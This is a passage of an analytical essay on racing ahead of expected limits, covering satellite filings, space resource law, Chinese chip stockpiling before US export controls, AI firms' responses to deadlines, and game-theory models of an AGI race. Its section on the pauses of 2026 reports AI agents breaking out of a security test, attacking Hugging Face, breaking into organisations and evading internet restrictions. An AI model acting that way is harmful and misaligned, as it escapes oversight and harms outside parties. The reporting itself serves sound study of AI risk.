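Lindley's count leaves out the windows that passed without war, as does Taylor's claim that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Lindley's 23 wars would mean that states attacked in almost half of their windows if they had 50 between 1816 and 1997, but in fewer than 5% if they had 500. He acknowledges that his percentages compare types of war and can't show whether wars like these 23 are common.

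Lebow's 88 cases have the same limit, because all of them are uses of force. Neither data set includes two American presidents' decisions over nine years not to attack the Soviet Union.

MacDonald and Parent avoided this gap by choosing cases based on whether a state was in decline. Researchers could do something similar with nuclear programmes, because there are few of them and historians know roughly when most began. It is harder to decide what counts as one opportunity. The years from 1946 to 1954 could count as a single unused window or as nine, one for each year in which an American president might have attacked. If researchers count each year separately, an attack that ends a ten-year window counts as one in ten rather than one in one, which makes states look far more patient.

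## Satellite orbits and resources in space

Claiming room for a satellite is much less dangerous than acting on the atomic window, which would have meant a world war. A government files a form with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, and the ITU often gives priority to whoever filed first.

### Priority by filing date

Satellites need radio frequencies to communicate with the ground, and two that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other. Governments therefore tell the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) which orbits and frequencies a planned system will use, years before launch. In some frequency bands, operators resolve conflicts among themselves. In others, the ITU gives priority to whoever files first, which protects that operator from interference but doesn't give it ownership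 of the orbit. Anyone who files later has to negotiate with the earlier operator or show that the new satellites won't interfere.

The operator then has seven years to bring the filing into use. For a *constellation*, a fleet of satellites that work together, one satellite in one orbital plane is enough (Zhang 2022, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*), even though the filing may cover thousands of satellites.

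Filing with the ITU costs very little compared with building satellites. In 1997 the ITU's council introduced charges to recover its costs, but member states rejected fees meant to discourage excessive filing. The ITU also began asking for details such as the planned manufacturer and launch company, though not in every band. Companies can choose which government files for them, and some governments charge less or ask fewer questions. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports that Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX.

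### Paper satellites

*Paper satellites* are satellites that exist only in filings for orbital positions. Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people with no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Intelsat, which then ran most international satellite links, protested, and Tonga settled for six. A company called Tongasat leased them to foreign operators. Many winners of the Oklahoma land runs similarly sold their plots within weeks.

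The ITU's members have removed this incentive in some bands. In 1988 they adopted a plan that reserves geostationary capacity for every country, whether or not it is ready to launch, so no country has to hurry to claim its reserved slot.

No such plan covers low Earth orbit, where most new constellations go. Falle and colleagues searched the ITU's database for constellations of ten or more satellites filed from 2017 to 2022, leaving out repeat filings where they could. They found more than 300 constellations totaling over a million satellites, at least 115 times the number then working in orbit. Eight had more than 10,000 satellites. Rwanda filed the largest, with 337,320 satellites, and media reports linked it to E-Space, a company registered in France.

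According to the study, most of these satellites will probably never fly, but not every filing is speculative. Some projects run out of money. Others may ask for more than they need in order to attract investors, resell the rights or keep spectrum for later, which regulators call *spectrum warehousing*. An outsider can't easily tell an honest failure from a speculative claim because the paperwork is the same for both.

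### Do the milestones work?

In 2019 the ITU's members added milestones for constellations in certain bands. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within nine years of filing, 50% within 12 and all of them within 14. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* describes the aim as balancing operators' needs against the need to prevent warehousing, which means holding spectrum without using it. India had warned in a paper to the ITU that too long a period would let operators do this.

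Filings rose after the milestones took effect. Of the million satellites Falle and colleagues counted over six years, more than 900,000 were filed for in this later period, which was roughly the second half. Even without the Rwandan filing, the later figure would be over 560,000. The milestones didn't stop very large filings, but there might have been even more without them. SpaceX began launching its Starlink internet satellites in bulk in 2019, which gave others a reason to file.

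The penalty for missing a milestone is probably too weak to deter anyone. According to SpaceNews, an operator loses rights in proportion to the number of satellites it failed to launch. A homesteader who didn't live on the land, by contrast, lost the whole plot. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 satellites but files for 10,000. If it has launched 1,000 when the 14 years are up, it keeps the rights for those, just as if it had filed for 1,000 at the start, and in the meantime it has had an option on 9,000 more.

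The milestones also have not yet applied to anyone who filed after 2019, because the earliest 10% deadline for such a filing falls in late 2028. A related American rule has already been tested. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, required Amazon to have 1,616 broadband satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the FCC waived the deadline, so Amazon could keep building, but took away its spectrum priority until March 2028. SpaceX had opposed the extension. Temporarily losing priority seems a sensible penalty for a company that was late but was launching satellites. It is less clear that it would deter a company that never meant to launch.

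Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large filings, limits on constellation size, or bonds that operators get back after removing their satellites from orbit. Fees and bonds would make a large claim expensive from the start. Wright and Falle, both from that group, add in *One million paper satellites* that the ITU might not be able to adopt such changes until its conference in 2027 or the next one in 2031. A long wait for stricter rules gives operators a reason to file early, especially if the new rules exempt existing filings.

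### The filings of 2025 and 2026

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in some 14 constellations. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each. The Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation filed for both. It had registered only on 30 December and had no website, according to Hill in *Weekly Wrap*.

The date suggests haste, but the reason for it is unclear. China may have wanted to file before the 2027 conference, or it may have set up the institute to handle paperwork for an older plan. Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* in the state-run China Daily, present the filings as part of a race for scarce orbital slots and spectrum. They add that China won't secure the rights until it passes technical review and meets the launch milestones. The lawyer Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite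 Filing*, thinks the filing is too large to be a near-term plan. In June, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) gave a higher total, which may be a new filing or a different count. It put the number of Chinese-made satellites in orbit at 1,300 to 1,900.

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. It said they would meet the growing demand for AI computing with near-constant solar power, and called them a first step towards a civilisation that can use all the Sun's energy. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company asked to be exempt from the deployment milestones and the bond that operators normally post. It also asked to skip the usual processing round, in which companies that apply by a closing date share the spectrum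 on equal terms.

The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, but set milestones. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the dates, which are spaced the same as the ITU's. The Chinese dates below rest on the assumption that CTC-1 and CTC-2 use bands that the ITU's milestones cover.

| Required in orbit | CTC-1 and CTC-2 together | Starmind |
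|---|---|---|
| First satellite | December 2032 | November 2033 |
| 10% | about 19,300 by December 2034 | 100,000 by November 2035 |
| 50% | 96,714 by December 2037 | 500,000 by November 2038 |
| All | 193,428 by December 2039 | 1,000,000 by November 2040 |

To meet the third deadline after just meeting the second, SpaceX would have to launch more than 130,000 satellites a year for three years. It had about 11,000 Starlinks in orbit in November 2026. Amazon said in its petition against the application, quoted by Crisolago in *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*, that launching a million satellites would take over 220 years. That estimate assumes about 4,500 satellites a year, with hardly any increase in the launch rate. Ziady reports in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres* that SpaceX told investors it hoped to start as early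 as 2028, but also that the technology was "unproven" and might never pay.

Starmind would mainly take up space in orbit rather than spectrum. The satellites would communicate mostly by laser, and SpaceX asked to use its backup radio frequencies without protection from interference. No international body assigns altitudes in low orbit, so later operators have to steer around whoever fills one first. Amazon complained that approval would make every other operator plan around a constellation that might never exist.

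SpaceX still needs permission to go above 600 km and would lose its authorisation if it missed a milestone, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The FCC's treatment of Amazon suggests it might grant more time instead. Astronomers objected that the satellites would spoil the night sky, but the FCC said this was outside its powers. Four other American companies plan orbital data centres, and by July applicants had asked the FCC to approve more than 1.7 million satellites in all, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026). About 16,000 satellites were working in orbit that year.

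### A race for resources beyond Earth

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that fast AI-driven growth could start a race for much larger prizes. They think AI that can do research as well as people would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, and they expect this progress to keep making launches cheaper. Robotic spacecraft could then mine the Moon and asteroids at a profit.

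Next, industry starts to expand by itself. Today a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers to operate them. If robots can do nearly all skilled work, they can build more robots, factories and power plants without that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

Growth at that speed would eventually exceed what the Earth can supply. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is itself about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and another 31 times to match the Sun's whole output. These 44 doublings would take 44 years at one a year, or a little over seven years at one every two months.

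Property law in space is ambiguous, so a leading country or company could build solar farms and mines there and be hard to remove. Its holdings could last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which used its military technology to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws power from that land. They think settled star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of them might never change. The leader could come to dominate everyone else without fighting or making anyone poorer.

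The Russian example is selective. Britain and France claimed much of Africa in the 1880s and 1890s and had lost nearly all of it by 1970. But they lost it largely because the people who lived there wanted them gone, so the argument fits uninhabited resources, such as asteroids, better than it fits Russia's conquests.

### How soon, and how large a lead

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose two rivals expand at the same rate, doubling every *T* years, and one starts *L* years earlier. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large. If both keep growing until nothing is left to take, its share of the total is

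2^(*L*/*T*) / (1 + 2^(*L*/*T*)).

A one-year lead leaves the leader with 59% if industry doubles every two years, and 98% if it doubles every two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they can't be sure how fast growth would get, but they expect it to start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots. A slow start gives rivals time to catch up or object.

Feasibility is a serious problem too. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself even on Earth, where spare parts and technicians are close by. In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office warned that orbital data centres would have trouble getting rid of heat. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come about every 26 months and the trip usually takes more than half a year, so rivals would see a large expedition coming.

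It is also unclear why anyone would hurry to leave Earth. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could give people a hundred times as much energy as they use now. Early mines in space might therefore lose money for years. That would make a race wasteful but still possible, since settlers claimed land long before it was worth farming when the first claim was permanent. But France had to leave Fashoda even though Marchand's 130 soldiers had arrived first. If arriving early secured nothing in space either, a race would be unlikely.

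### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 limits what a state can gain by arriving first. No state may claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, even by using or occupying it. Companies can't escape the treaty, because each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The ban on claiming territory may have been easier to agree on in 1967 because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of reaching the Moon first.

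But the treaty lets every state explore and use space freely, and it doesn't mention mining. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, though not the asteroid or the Moon itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The comparison works less well for a mine, which stays in one place and can use up the best deposit.

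An operator could also end up controlling ground it doesn't own. States must avoid harmful interference with one another's activities, and they keep ownership of what they land. In the Artemis Accords of 2020, the United States and its partners agreed to declare safety zones around their operations. Others should coordinate with them before coming close. If a company put equipment at one of the few places near the Moon's south pole with almost constant sunlight, a safety zone around it might work much like a claim to the land. Under the Accords, the zones are temporary and operators must respect free access, but nobody has tested how that would work when two operators want the same spot.

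The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system for sharing resources once mining became feasible. Fewer than twenty states have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A party to the Outer Space Treaty can also leave with a year's notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want clearer rules long before anyone can profit from breaking them, partly because clear rules would make violations obvious, and other countries would then be more likely to step in while they still could.

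### The Antarctic freeze

Governments stopped the race for territory in Antarctica after it had begun. By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. Those three countries tried to strengthen their claims by building bases, opening post offices and removing one another's flags. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

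Twelve countries signed the *Antarctic Treaty* in December 1959. Article IV left existing claims in place but required no one to recognise them or give them up. It banned new or larger claims and said that no action taken while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken a claim. A new base could still be useful for research, but it no longer counted as evidence of ownership. Article IV goes further than a cut-off rule because it recognises none of the holdings.

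The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has lasted for more than sixty years, though some governments have hedged against its end. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where her son was born in January 1978, and Chile later did something similar. Under Article IV, a birth there can't support a claim while the treaty is in force, so Argentina presumably thought the birth might help its claim one day.

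Territorial claims were also easier to freeze in Antarctica than they would be in space. In 1959 nobody knew of anything there worth the cost of mining, so the claimants gave up little. When mining began to look possible, Article IV wasn't enough, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining. A clause like Article IV for space would stop a company from using its mine to support a claim to own the site, but the company could still keep the metal it extracted.

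## What AI companies and states have done ahead of expected limits

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly restricted what Chinese companies can buy to develop AI. The restrictions cover *accelerators* (the chips that train and run AI models), the fast memory that sits beside them, and the machines that make both. The main rounds came in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025. An export control works much like a cut-off rule, because buyers keep whatever reaches them before it takes effect. Chinese companies had much more warning of some rounds than others, so their purchases are a fairly good test of whether a deadline makes people hurry.

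### Little warning in 2022

The American export rules of 7 October 2022 took effect within two weeks. The clearest warning had come in August, when American officials told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to stop selling its best ones to China. That was too late to order chipmaking machines, which take six months to a year to arrive, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). To have a machine by October, a buyer had to order it by about April.

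The import figures show no rush to buy before the U.S. restrictions. Caixin's *China Slashes Purchases of Chipmaking Equipment as U.S. Restrictions Bite* (2022) reports a fall in October, and Bloomberg's *China's Imports of Chip-Making Gear Drop to Lowest Since Mid-2020* (2022) reports a larger one in November. China bought $349 million of American machines that November, which Executive Gov (2022) puts at nearly 30% less than in September and about half as much as a year earlier. That implies purchases of about $500 million in September and roughly $700 million in November 2021. September would probably have been a stronger month if Chinese companies had been hurrying. Demand for electronics was also collapsing, and imports fell even from countries that had no new controls yet.

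### Machines and accelerators in 2023

The next round of controls took longer because the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the chipmaking machines, to join. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (the step that prints circuits onto silicon), could still ship some restricted machines until the end of the year. The United States tightened its own rules in October.

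This time buyers had months of notice, and imports rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* describes record purchases by the summer, and the South China Morning Post reports more stockpiling in October. Lithography machines account for much of the increase. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* describes a surge that lasted until December, just before the Dutch exemption ended.

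| Period | China's imports of chipmaking machines | Change on a year earlier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $2.4 billion | −27% | Caixin |
| November 2022 | $2.3 billion | more than −40% | Bloomberg |
| June–July 2023 | $5.0 billion | +70% | Tom's Hardware |
| July–September 2023 | $8.75 billion | +93% | TechNode |
| October 2023 | $4.3 billion | about +80% | South China Morning Post |
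| All of 2023 | $27.4 billion | +46% | Hsiao |

All these figures come from Chinese customs data, though the reports may not cover exactly the same machines. The increases also look larger because imports had slumped in 2022.

ASML (2023) instead told investors that for two years it had been able to fill well under half of Chinese demand, so customers took machines as soon as any became available. According to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024), customers had ordered many of the machines that ASML sold to China in 2023 by the end of 2022. Those orders could still have been a response to the October 2022 controls, but customers could hardly have placed them to beat a Dutch rule that nobody had yet announced.

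Sales stayed high after the deadlines, though they should have dropped if the deadlines had only brought purchases forward. China's share of ASML's system sales reached a record 49% in the first quarter of 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up*. TechNode's *Half of Japan's chip-making equipment exports headed to China in Q1* (2024) reports that Japanese exports of chipmaking and display equipment to China were up 82% in the same quarter. Most of the machines were older types that remained legal. Chinese companies may have been preparing for controls on those too, or just building factories.

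*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20% in 2025, but it was 33%, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The share did not fall to 19% until the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026), though a share can also fall because other customers are buying more.

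The evidence of a rush for accelerators is more direct. In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, $4 billion for delivery in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* attributes the orders to fear of new controls, though Mobile World Live's *Chinese companies splash $5B on Nvidia AI chips* says buyers also feared a worldwide shortage. Some companies ordered a different Nvidia chip, the L40S, in case Washington banned the ones they were using, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations*.

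The United States announced its new chip rules on 17 October 2023 and gave companies 30 days' notice. Nvidia tried to use the month to deliver some of its 2024 orders early. A week later, officials told the company that the rules applied immediately and also covered the L40S, Fortune (2023) reports. But China's total chip imports were down by almost 20% in value over the first nine months of the year, according to South China Morning Post's *China's chip imports decline 15% in first nine months of 2023* (2023). The hurry was therefore for the few products that buyers expected to lose, so general economic growth is an unlikely cause.

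### Seven million stacks of memory

*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and AI accelerators need it to run large models well. The US export controls of 2022 and 2023 did not restrict most HBM sales to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Chinese companies expected this to change. By August 2024, Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM for months, and China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year, according to sources quoted by Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*.

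The United States announced its ban on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in December. They also write that Samsung exported as much as it could throughout the quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement. They favour stricter controls, and theirs seems to be the only detailed estimate. Even so, this is the clearest example of a rush in the final weeks, because HBM is small, Samsung had it to sell, and the rule left time to ship it.

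### The H20 orders of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, to comply with the 2023 rules. In 2024, Chinese companies began preparing for a ban on the H20 too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One executive said the whole industry had seen the ban coming, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more.

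On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips since late January and could not ship another $2.5 billion it had expected to sell by the end of April (NVIDIA, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter. If Liu's figure is right, buyers had received less than a third of what they ordered. The buyers had predicted the ban but not its date, and officials gave them no grace period.

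Some of those orders came from rising demand rather than fear of a ban. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable AI model in January, and The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* cites earlier reports that the model had set off a surge in demand for H20s. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was also up 73% on a year earlier that quarter, so Chinese purchases would probably have grown a lot anyway. But companies that only want to meet rising demand don't usually ask for a year's supply in a few months.

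### How much time the stockpiles bought

Stockpiling costs money even when a ban comes. Suppose a company will need an accelerator in a year. It costs 100 now and will cost 80 then, and borrowing 100 for a year costs 5, so buying early wastes 25 if no ban comes. If a ban would add 100 to the later cost of the same computing power, perhaps because the company would have to smuggle chips or buy more of a weaker one, buying early makes sense once the chance of a ban exceeds 25%. For memory, the threshold can be zero because prices can rise. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that the cost of ordinary memory chips rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, so anyone who foresaw that had reason to stock up even without a ban.

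Patel and colleagues estimate China's stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's best accelerators, the Ascend 910C. How long that lasts depends on how fast Huawei can make the rest of the chip, and estimates differ widely. The stock would last two years at their figure of about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, but at least eight at the US government's figure of no more than 200,000, which the House Select Committee quotes. Huawei itself thought it had enough for a year, according to industry sources cited by TrendForce.

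Patel and colleagues expected the HBM to run short by the end of 2025. They forecast that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. At that rate, CXMT would need six and a half years to produce as much as the stockpile held, but Huawei was on course to use it up in about two. Beijing seems to have agreed about the shortage, since in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines.

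Huawei's other large stock was 2.9 million processor dies (the silicon at the centre of each accelerator) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei obtained them by evading controls already in force, rather than by buying before controls took effect.

Stockpiled chipmaking machines helped Chinese companies for longer than stockpiled memory did, because a factory uses up memory but can run a machine for many years. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process about 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines at the end of 2025 and might reach 80,000 in 2027. They think Chinese buyers also benefited from poor coordination between the United States and its allies. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese companies ordered years' worth of equipment from suppliers in those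 countries.

Some of the buying turned out to be unnecessary. CXMT bought several years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist, but the United States had not done so by September 2025. The ban on the H20 lasted only a few months. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to get China to export rare-earth minerals again.

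### Memory, power and money

Inputs are also scarce for companies that face no ban, and a company may secure them because it needs them or because it wants to keep them from others. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month. Patel and colleagues expect CXMT to make 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of the world total, so the letters covered up to about half of world production. If the suppliers delivered that much, OpenAI's rivals would be short of memory. But the letters did not commit OpenAI to buy anything, and it may have wanted the memory for its own use, since it plans to install millions of accelerators that all need memory.

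Google agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own accelerators, although the two companies sell competing models. A company that wanted chips mainly to keep them from rivals would not rent them to one. Google also owns part of Anthropic, which gave it another reason to help, but the following month Amazon signed a $38 billion contract to supply OpenAI, in which it owned no stake.

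Governments have tried to deny inputs to rivals much more openly than AI companies have. American export controls are meant to do this, and China responded by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals and magnets.

Requests for electricity connections look more like the satellite filings. A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same planned data centre and build it wherever power is available first. In Texas, requests from large users rose from about 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 200 a year later, far more than anyone expects to build. AEP Ohio, a utility, had 30 gigawatts of requests from data centres. In 2025 regulators let it charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less, and requests fell to 13 gigawatts. Developers had apparently made more than half of the requests, by capacity, only because asking was nearly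 free.

Data centres are expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware report on their first-quarter results. Some of their executives describe such spending partly as insurance. In 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Both were worried about falling behind, which is a reason to hurry, but neither was talking about keeping anything from a competitor.

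Revenue supports the simpler explanation that customers want the product. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, but this measures spending by AI companies and their suppliers, which would also happen in a race. What users pay is better evidence, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year. If demand is growing that fast, a company could reasonably order everything it can get without thinking about its rivals, although it would also have to judge how long the growth will last.

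### A European deadline that nobody rushed to beat

The European Union's AI Act set a cut-off date for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers had to meet its requirements immediately for any model they put on the European market from 2 August 2025, but had until August 2027 for models already on the market. A developer with a nearly finished model could therefore gain two years to comply by releasing it in July 2025.

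The leading developers did not move their releases ahead of the Act's cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Releasing either model a week earlier would have been enough. xAI released Grok 4 in early July, but nothing suggests that it chose the date because of the Act.

The extra two years gave developers little benefit. A leading model is out of date within months, and its successor would have to comply anyway. The requirements mostly covered documentation, copyright and safety testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they would sign the EU's voluntary code on how to meet them. The European Commission also could not impose fines until August 2026. Chinese companies had a stronger reason to rush to buy memory, because a ban would cut off something they could not easily replace.

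### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* says it also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

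OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. This time it said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It also dropped plans to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, Reuters reported.

These pauses show what rivals do when a leader stops, but not how companies behave before an expected limit, because they followed accidents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI said Amodei was right. Zuckerberg suggested that the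 industry didn't need to slow down together, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

The companies therefore matched one another on inspection, which takes them little time. By early October there was no sign that any other large developer had stopped training because OpenAI had. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had made itself less likely to match a pause in February, when it dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead.

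There is also no good evidence that anyone sped up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of users. Both were close in time to OpenAI's second pause, but training and testing a model takes months, so neither company could have started its model in response. A release brought forward by a few weeks would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish their original planned dates.

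Amodei's proposal could give developers a reason to hurry, because a company that expects a limit on training might want to finish its largest run first. Early training runs would be harder to detect than imports of chipmaking machines into China, which customs officers record, because no one outside a company records when it starts a run. If companies did bring runs forward in the autumn of 2026, the first public evidence would probably come months later, when they released the models.

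## Models of a race to deploy AGI

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to deploy AGI before a rival does, so researchers study that decision with game theory. They reach different conclusions about whether fear of a disaster would slow a race, mostly because they assume different things about the rival.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of a race to deploy AGI. It assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and that safety work slows a team down. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0.

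How much a team minds losing depends on its *enmity*, *e*. At *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it is as good as winning. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ, and Δ is smaller than *e*, it chooses a safety level of

Δ/*e*.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe win. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up, so it prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it. With a lead of Δ = 0.1 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader therefore accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

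Suppose there are two such teams and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 0.5. The average chance of disaster is then 83%. With five teams it is 92%, and with two teams that have half the enmity it is 67%. If the two original teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, it would be 75%. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls this last effect surprising, since one might expect better information to make people more careful. (The percentages are so high because a range of 0.5 makes safety expensive compared with skill.)

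In this model, teams choose how careful to be but not when to act. Even the worst disaster is also no worse for a team than losing to a hated rival.

### When to deploy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, draft, May 2026) studies timing instead. It takes the preemption game and adds a disaster that hurts both players.

Let *V* be the value of AGI if it works safely, *π* the chance that it does, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If it fails, each player loses *D*. The player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the prize. The leader can then expect

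(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both. When a player compares leading with following, it drops out, and leading is better if

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Deployment is worth its risk, compared with nobody deploying, only if the leader's own payoff is positive:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

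Suppose deployment costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe, each player loses 10 in a disaster, and the follower gets none of the prize. Each player prefers to go first once the prize exceeds 2, but the leader expects a net gain only if it exceeds 12. At a prize of 6, for example, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5. If each player loses 20 in a disaster instead, the second threshold rises to 22 but the first stays at 2. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region".

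The draft's proofs contain two slips, but the results survive them. In the draft, the condition for the region to exist depends on the size of the prize, which it shouldn't. Setting the first threshold below the second gives

*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)),

so when the follower gets nothing, any disaster cost at all creates a region. The draft also subtracts the upper threshold from the lower one to get the region's width, which gives a negative number that falls as *D* grows. Subtracting the other way round, the region widens by (1 − *π*)/((1 − *S*)*π*) for each unit of *D*, which is 1 in the example.

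Even a player that counts its own losses correctly would deploy earlier than is best for the two players together. In the original example, the players lose a combined 20 in a disaster, so deployment benefits them jointly only if the prize exceeds 22.

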